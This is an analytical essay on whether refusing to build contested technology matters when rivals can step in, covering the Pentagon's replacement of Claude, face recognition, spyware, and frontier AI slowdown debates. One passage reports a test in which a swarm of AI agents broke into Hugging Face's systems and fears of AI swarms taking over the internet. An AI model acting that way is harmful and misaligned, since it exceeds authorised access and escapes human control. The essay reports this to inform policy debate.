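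There is little good evidence on how the replacements compare. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had a stake in the switch going well. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's set-up, which doesn't let staff build AI agents or connect the tool to their email. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model is better.

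Neither refusal seems to have left the Pentagon without a working product. Google served out its contract. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Amodei said a priority was to make sure troops didn't lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations". There are decent reasons for a careful handover, especially during a war. But a delay in finding a replacement protects people from a technology only if the company that refuses also stops supplying it, and in these two cases the company kept supplying it during the delay.

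The courts have since disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) still treated that request as undecided and predicted that the court would probably grant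 it. A win for Anthropic would lift the label but would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again.

### What the Pentagon replaced

Anthropic had been willing to keep supplying Claude for everything except two uses. By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude for the ordinary work of sorting and summarising, which Anthropic had never objected to. Other companies have agreed to terms that may allow the two refused uses, but no public evidence shows that their models have been used for either. Using the models in autonomous weapons may not yet be practical. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current large language models are too slow and too big to run on something like a drone. Other companies have signed, as predicted, but the prediction that someone else would do what Anthropic refused to do is still untested.

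The quick replacement is unsurprising because OpenAI, Google and xAI already had comparable models. Neither case comes close to testing what would happen if the only company able to build something refused.

Unlike ordinary customers, the Pentagon could also punish a supplier for refusing. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, a reading of the law that many lawyers rejected. Nolan notes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing the same terms. Other companies may therefore have been willing to take Anthropic's place partly because they feared similar treatment, as well as because they wanted the contracts. Fear can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI announced its deal within hours.

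The dispute has made it easier for the Pentagon to replace a company that refuses. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon's "number one idea" was now to have several. If another company objects to a use, the Pentagon will already have its rivals' models installed.

### What the supporters of military AI say

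In 2018, Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, defended military work by saying that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is going to be in trouble". Brad Smith of Microsoft, who also defended it, wanted the people who defend the United States to have "the nation's best technology". Both remarks, which Data Center Dynamics quotes, imply that refusals have consequences, at least if enough companies refuse or the best one does. That is a serious reason to accept a contract, but it is hard to reconcile with the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

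Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has made the prediction about foreign rivals instead. In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, he wrote that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about the merits of military AI. He may well be right. If so, someone in the United States has a reason to build such systems, but it doesn't follow that Palantir must, because the country plainly had other candidates after Maven.

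Peter Thiel, one of Palantir's founders, rejected a similar argument that he thought Google was using to justify working with China. In a speech that The Next Web quotes, he called it "seemingly treasonous" for Google to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. He suggested that Google's managers had told themselves China would steal the technology if they didn't hand it over, and he called this bad, short-term thinking. The Next Web points out that Google's project was a search engine and that its alleged dealings were with the Chinese government, not the army.

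Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, comes closer to the better-builder argument. He has argued that armies already use weapons that kill without a human decision, such as land mines, and that there is no moral high ground in a mine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. His argument depends on what the new weapon would replace. If an army would otherwise lay ordinary mines, a more discriminating weapon could save lives. The argument is much weaker if the alternative is a human operator or no attack.

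Pentagon officials mostly argued about authority. They said of Anthropic that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of "a critical capability". Hegseth wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. Amodei answered that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. A supplier can hold a buyer hostage only if it is hard to replace, so officials who feared this were conceding that one company's refusal could matter, at least for a while.

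The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that "all lawful purposes" contracts set a precedent for more capable models, even if today's are unsuited to weapons, and that companies will find it hard to tighten the terms later. On this view, a refusal can matter even if the buyer finds another supplier that year, because the terms each company accepts become the starting point for the next negotiation.

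### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States reason similarly about one another. The Intercept reported that the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. A government that sees AI this way will expect its rivals to build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, whether or not it builds them itself.

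Diplomats have discussed limits on these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. In 2026 Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate" and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

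In the contract disputes, Microsoft could take over work that Google gave up, but in these talks no other country can sign a treaty on Russia's behalf. The convention also works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. When a major military power says that limits are futile because others will build the weapons anyway, it is partly describing a result that its own vote helps decide. The consensus rule also gives reluctant states considerable influence over the drafting, so any text they accept by 2028 may be weak.

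Timing still matters, because the builders can work without new rules during two more years of talks. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

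## Who built surveillance tools that others held back?

The Pentagon found substitutes quickly because rival companies already had comparable products. A tool for searching for strangers by face took much longer to replace. Google said in 2011 that it had built one and withheld it. By 2019, a small New York company, Clearview AI, was selling a far stronger one to American police.

### From Google to Clearview

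Google's doubts about face recognition were public by 2010, the year its Buzz social network exposed whom people emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Google delayed launching the technology, which could have helped people track strangers. Hartmut Neven, whose face-recognition company Google had bought in 2006, said the technology could already match names to public photos. He told CNN, in *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, that people asked for it "all the time", but that Google had to be more conservative than "a little startup that has nothing to lose".

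In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said the company was unlikely to offer a face-search database. He added that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line", according to Computerworld's *Google won't dabble in facial recognition search system*. Later that month he went further and told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," a remark quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*

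Facebook also built such a tool and kept it internal. In *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill says that both companies also bought small start-ups doing the same thing, which kept the technology off the market for longer. In the autumn of 2019, Hill learned of Clearview, which had copied 3 billion faces from the public internet. A Florida detective who had tried it on a stack of unsolved cases told her that he got "hit after hit after hit". Its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. Hill looked for a technical mastermind and never quite found one, as she says in The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023). She concluded that Clearview stood out for its willingness to cross ethical lines that others wouldn't, rather than for its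 technology.

So Schmidt's prediction came true after about eight years, but it is harder to say how much of that delay Google and Facebook caused. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told a Minnesota audience the withheld system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on photo if at least 13 pictures of that person were online. Clearview advertised 99% accuracy. Some of the delay was therefore the time the technology took to improve, and nobody could have sold Clearview's product in 2011. The lag was only about five years in Russia, where a company launched FindFace in 2016 to match photos of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte.

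The two companies withheld a finished product, but they also helped supply the knowledge and photos that a successor needed to build one. Their researchers published influential face-recognition methods in 2014 and 2015, and Hill faults Facebook for not doing more to stop others from copying its users' photos.

However, Clearview replaced only part of what Google could have released. It sells mainly to police, whereas a Google product might have reached anyone with a phone. The nearest substitute for the public is PimEyes, a website that searches a smaller database. According to UVA Law's transcript of a talk by Hill, PimEyes charges $30 a month for 25 searches a day, and nothing stops customers from looking up other people. One user told her he had found the real names of women in pornography and then searched for naked photos of his female Facebook friends. A free search by Google would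 presumably have drawn many more users like him.

### What laws could still change

Once Clearview existed, one of its investors, David Scalzo, said that "you can't ban technology", even if it might lead to a dystopian future. *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible* (Read, 2020) called this attitude a founding principle of Silicon Valley and disputed it. A law can restrict who may sell a face-search engine, what they may put in it and where customers may use it, even though Scalzo is probably right that no law can make people forget how to build one.

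Illinois is the clearest example. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before using someone's faceprint, or pay $5,000 per violation. In New York, the owner of Madison Square Garden used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including one who was chaperoning her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The demand and the software were the same at the company's Chicago theatre, but Hill told The Markup that it doesn't use the technology there because of the Illinois law.

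Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have found that Clearview broke their privacy laws, and Hill reports that it stopped doing business in Europe. Getting it to delete Europeans' faces has proved much harder. Clearview's database had grown to 40 billion images by the time of Hill's talk and to 60 billion by 2026, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. The Czech article says the attempt to enforce European privacy law against the company is going badly. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a US federal appeals court threw out a nationwide settlement with people in the database, partly because its benefits were "meager".

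Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the company was still fighting the fine in the Court of Appeal in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a campaign group, argued in court that serving foreign police doesn't exempt a company from British law. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's reply that it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business. A company has reason to exaggerate such a threat in court, but the claim is still hard to reconcile with the view of Clearview's own investor that the law can't stop this technology.

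Police demand for Clearview is strong, partly because it works. Homeland Security investigators first used it on a photo of a man abusing a child, found him in the background of an Instagram picture, and then bought a subscription. Hill thinks cases like this make a complete ban unlikely. She points instead to rules on how the tool is used, such as those Massachusetts has passed for police searches.

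### The pauses of June 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies stepped back from selling face recognition to American police within four days. They made different promises:

| Company | June 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose face recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
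| Amazon | Paused police use of its Rekognition face matching for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Promised no sales to US police departments until a national law was in place | Tightened its terms in 2022 and 2024 to bar US police from using its AI services for face recognition |

None of these policies has an end date. Microsoft's depends on a law that Congress had not passed by the start of 2026. But IBM's and Amazon's policies are limited in scope. IBM said its British contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not a general-purpose product. Amazon's pause covers only matching faces in criminal investigations, and by 2024 the FBI was planning to use Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons.

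The pauses reduced supply only slightly, because none of the three companies had much of this market. Microsoft said it wasn't selling face recognition to American police departments anyway. Most departments bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Rank One, or from Clearview, and those companies kept selling. In 2023 Ton-That told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million Clearview searches. The market was similar to the crowded software market described earlier.

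Amazon had said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules, but Congress didn't write them. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) reports that by 2023 more than 20 US cities and states had banned or restricted police use of face recognition, though some later reversed course. San Francisco's ban dates from 2019, before the companies acted, so they didn't start this. A city ban also stops the police department from buying from another seller, which one seller's pause can't do.

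### Face recognition in glasses

In 2021 Meta, formerly Facebook, considered including face recognition in its first smart glasses but left it out. At an internal meeting that year Andrew Bosworth, now its chief technology officer, called wide access to the technology "a debate we need to have with the public", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meta also shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos and deleted more than a billion face templates. It had just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law.

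Others soon showed that the glasses could be used to identify people anyway. In 2024 two Harvard students paired Meta's Ray-Bans with a commercial face-search tool and identified strangers on the Boston subway in real time, according to a coalition letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026). Clearview, which supplies police, also has a prototype that runs its app on augmented-reality glasses, and Hill has tried it. But neither project is a close substitute for a feature that Meta could switch on for millions of customers.

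By 2026 Meta was reconsidering. A memo quoted in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) recommended launching the feature, called Name Tag, "during a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Publicly, Meta said, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not" (quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*). In June WIRED found working code for the feature in Meta's phone app. Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the code had been there since January and had reached 50 million phones.

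Meta removed its facial recognition system for smart glasses the day after WIRED reported on it, and denied that the timing was related. Ordinary users never had access. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* reports that an outside researcher got the system to recognise a face he had added by hand. Meta has not since announced a launch or a permanent decision against one.

People wanted to recognise strangers in 2021 too, so demand can't explain why Meta changed its mind. The technology had improved, but according to Huang and Perloff's *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade*, less aggressive regulators in Washington had also emboldened Meta, Google and others to reconsider their limits. If that is right, the earlier restraint depended heavily on what the companies expected regulators to do. State officials may yet change those expectations again.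 EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026) notes that the Texas attorney general had opened an investigation into Meta's glasses by May 2026.

### Spyware after the US blacklist

Commercial spyware is a test of what happens when a government tries to cut off a supplier, rather than the supplier choosing to stop. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone, read its messages and turn on its microphone. NSO says that it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals, and that encryption has left the police with few other ways to get this information. In 2022 its general counsel, Chaim Gelfand, told a European Parliament inquiry that NSO was trying to do the right thing, and that this was more than others in the industry were doing. This better-builder argument assumes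 that the others would get the business if NSO gave it up.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a licence. The department said governments had used NSO's tools against journalists, activists and embassy staff. The listing hurt NSO, which was already deep in debt, but did not prohibit foreign governments from buying Pegasus. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris gave up an attempt to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

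NSO had rivals. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that an exiled Egyptian politician's phone had been infected in 2021 with both Pegasus and Predator, a competing product sold by a group of companies called Intellexa. Two different governments appeared to be responsible. The infections came before the listing, so NSO's troubles did not create Intellexa. The United States blacklisted Intellexa too in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024, but Google's security researchers reported in December 2025 that it was still exploiting newly discovered flaws in phones and browsers.

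Paragon, another Israeli company, was founded in 2019 and presented itself as the responsible alternative that sold only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp said Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. Paragon then ended its contracts with Italy, where several of the targets lived. This weakens the assumption that customers of a more careful seller will use its tools more carefully, although Paragon did more than some rivals by cutting off a customer. By then an American investment firm had bought Paragon, and in August 2025 the US immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with it. American investors also acquired NSO later that year.

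The sellers' prediction therefore holds up fairly well for governments with money to spend. Outsiders can't tell whether rivals replaced *all* the hacking that NSO would have done, because the contracts are secret and the targets can't be counted from outside. Replacement is also more expensive for spyware than for face search, because Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on and each supplier has to keep finding or buying new ones. A stalker can afford PimEyes, but remote spyware of this quality still costs millions. Raising a supplier's costs can limit how many people the spyware is used on, even if it never disappears.

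### Refusal as an argument about demand

Chelsea Barabas, a scholar of technology and justice, came to question what customers wanted, which sellers usually take as given. She was working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a team that hoped to improve algorithms for deciding which defendants to release before trial. According to Prospect, community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would help to perpetuate an unjust system. The team then modelled the judges instead of the defendants, estimating the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

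On this view, refusing to build the algorithm for assessing defendants was partly a way to ask why courts were measuring the danger posed by defendants and not the errors made by judges, even if a court might well have found another team. Prospect compares this with American architects who campaigned against designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Their opponents said that less humane architects would do the work. The American Institute of Architects banned its members from such projects in 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003. The ban shows that a profession can change its own rules, but not that fewer cells have been built as a result. A prisoner held in a worse cell in the meantime would have a fair complaint.

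Whether a refusal starts a debate also depends on what the refuser says next. Schmidt described the dangers of face search in public and predicted that another company would build it. Newser reported that at the same event he warned governments against passing foolish laws that would keep Google out of their countries. Clearview demonstrated its product to a group of Democratic state attorneys general at a Rolling Stones concert in 2019, about six months before Hill's first article on the company. Some called it creepy, but none opened an investigation.

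## How do frontier AI companies use the argument, and how soon would rivals catch up?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have relied on the argument from demand since the beginning. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. By December he, Musk and others had founded OpenAI.

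Altman's email, which became public during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, is a better-builder argument. Altman at least named Google as the builder he expected, but he didn't explain why it would do the job badly or estimate how soon it would finish. He also promised that the new lab would support all regulation, so he wasn't claiming that laws would be useless.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He had some evidence for this, since Paul Werbos had described the training method backpropagation in a thesis twelve years before Hinton helped make it famous in 1986. But Hinton also told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" until Microsoft added a chatbot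 to Bing and threatened Google's main business. By that account, it mattered a good deal which company moved first.

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had expected AI to be less dangerous with the company in the field than without it. He relies mainly on what he calls the Race to the Top, in which one company's careful practices push others to copy them. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens, or how much the other companies then change.

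Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This counts against the view that AI will arrive on the same date whatever one company does, because if Anthropic's presence speeds up the field, its absence would slow it down, at least a little. Whether Anthropic's influence on safety justifies that acceleration is a separate moral question.

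### What Amodei changed his mind about

In a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He predicted that if one company "does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states "would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, described him in a critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

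Another part of Amodei's essay fits poorly with these predictions. He thought powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor, because the recipe was so simple. Yet he also proposed to hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. That could work only if building powerful AI takes more than demand and a simple recipe. The democracies could then use those years to build more carefully, which he described as a "slight moderation" of the pace.

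In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems. Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors. It wrote that an effective slowdown in AI would probably be good, but that one that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

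Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down outright, so that companies would have enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

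| Statement in 2026 | On slowing | On stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Substantial slowing is "untenable"; a "slight moderation" is possible | Untenable, because others would continue |
| Anthropic, June | Probably good if it works, dangerous if the least cautious catch up | Expects to join a pause if rivals verifiably do |
| Amodei, September | "We must slow the pace" | Pacing does not mean halting |
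| Amodei, November | "Slow down enough to navigate it safely" | "Both infeasible and undesirable" |

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, and neither was about rivals. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the danger had grown, but he didn't retract his prediction that others would build AI if Anthropic stopped. He now proposed restrictions that would bind the other companies as well as Anthropic.

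Amodei had also changed his mind about how useful a delay would be. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September he believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 pause did not depend on AI being inevitable, since a pause could have been achievable and still have been a waste of time.

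In November he gave three reasons for opposing a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Anthropic evidently doesn't think, then, that the certainty of being replaced justifies building AI under all conditions.

A week later, Amodei put more weight on the condition that others join in. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred a mixture of national regulation, chip controls and limits on copying. Since January, his position has changed a lot on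 slowing down but not very much on stopping.

### How rivals and critics responded

Altman replied to the September essay within hours, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the same post, he promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators (reproduced in full in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He told employees that the company was considering slowing its development of AI, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He also had a business interest, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

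Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. On the same stage where Amodei had spoken earlier, he urged the industry to run as fast as it could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He repeated the advice in an interview (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), and added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells, so Huang has at least as strong an interest in the outcome as Amodei does.

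Some critics see the call for a slowdown as marketing or a bid for power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, 龙 reported that critics made the same charge against the June paper, calling it another attempt to have regulators restrict the company's competitors. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the paper.

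Anthropic's support for a slowdown can be both sincere and self-interested. A slowdown that binds everyone suits whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not dismiss the danger, and he argued that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable, and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Measures that disadvantage Anthropic while leaving its rivals free are better evidence of its sincerity than support for rules that would bind them all.

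Other critics fear losing to China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes that case in its title. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the June proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but called Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers matter because a rival that catches up on test scores may still lack the factories, energy or staff to do much with its model.

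By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this leads others to join both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the safety standards at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate".

### Measuring the lag

Researchers can measure how far one group of models trails another by comparing the dates when each first reached the same score on a set of tests. The gap between those dates approximates the replacement lag for that level of ability.

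The gap between the leading American companies seems to be short. Amodei says they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He has a reason to stress how close the competition is, but recent releases broadly support his claim. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google took about a year to clearly match it. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later.

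Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It based the estimate on an index that combines many tests.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. In late 2024 Epoch put these models about a year behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. An estimate from October 2025 put the gap at about three months. That is hard to reconcile with the seven-month figure for China, since Chinese companies were by then making many of the best open-weight models. The discrepancy is a good reason to doubt that any of these figures is accurate to the nearest month.

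For misuse, the most important lag is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. A company can refuse dangerous requests to its closed model or cut off the customers who make them. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, users can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

These estimates are also about a year old, and the same lag in months leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. According to Anthropic, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. A model seven months behind the leader could complete tasks half as long at the old rate, but only about 30% as long at the new one. Public comparisons can also miss part of the lead, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

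Given these figures, Amodei's January prediction about companies looks roughly right. If Anthropic alone shut down, another American company would probably offer something as capable within months. His prediction about countries is harder to assess, but if all the American companies slowed down together, a Chinese lab might catch up in seven months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an early pause followed by hard negotiation with China.

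Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. If a shortage of chips can hold China back, Chinese demand for advanced AI will not by itself ensure that China catches up by any particular date.

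### When followers copy the leader

Followers can shorten the lag by copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than finding out by trial and error how to produce good answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a fairly convincing imitation of an OpenAI model, using 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had written.

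Later in 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested imitations of a proprietary model in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the imitations, but these had picked up the original's confident style more than its knowledge, and they improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models.

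Followers now have much better base models, so they can learn more from a leader's answers. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model in January 2025, it also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the reasoning model. This worked better than training a small model by the same trial and error used for the large one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges isn't enough to work out how many months any copying saved.

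Even so, copying complicates the claim that followers would get there anyway, because the lag is measured while the leader is still advancing and followers can learn from its new models. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and keeps pace only by copying, and that on its own it would advance at 70% of the leader's speed. If the leader stopped today, the follower would match today's models in about seven months, since it could still learn from what the leader had already released. It would then need about 17 months to make the progress the leader would have made in a year. A technology that the leader would have built in 12 months would therefore arrive in about 24, a delay of a year instead of the seven months that the measured lag suggests.

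The 70% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The calculation also assumes that no other leader remains to copy. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, followers could learn from those companies' models instead, and the delay would shrink to however many months the two were behind Anthropic. Followers' dependence on a leader therefore doesn't make any one American company much harder to replace. It matters more if all the companies worth copying slow down together.

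Withholding a model from the public also stops outsiders from copying its answers. But rivals can still learn that the model exists, and a company that knows such a project is possible can more easily justify funding its own.

### Models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own version in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

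The replacement lag was thus about six months, for a model that two people could copy from OpenAI's published description. Copying a frontier model today would cost vastly more, so far fewer groups could do it, though they include some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI used the time to study misuse. The feared flood of fake news didn't follow the full release, so it is hard to tell how much harm the delay prevented.

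Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a commercial rush. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed.

OpenAI had been building its own chatbots, so it did not launch ChatGPT just because Anthropic had held Claude back. An earlier Claude release might have started the same rush some months sooner, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush by about seven months at most. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, which became ChatGPT instead, and its example did not persuade its rivals to hold back.

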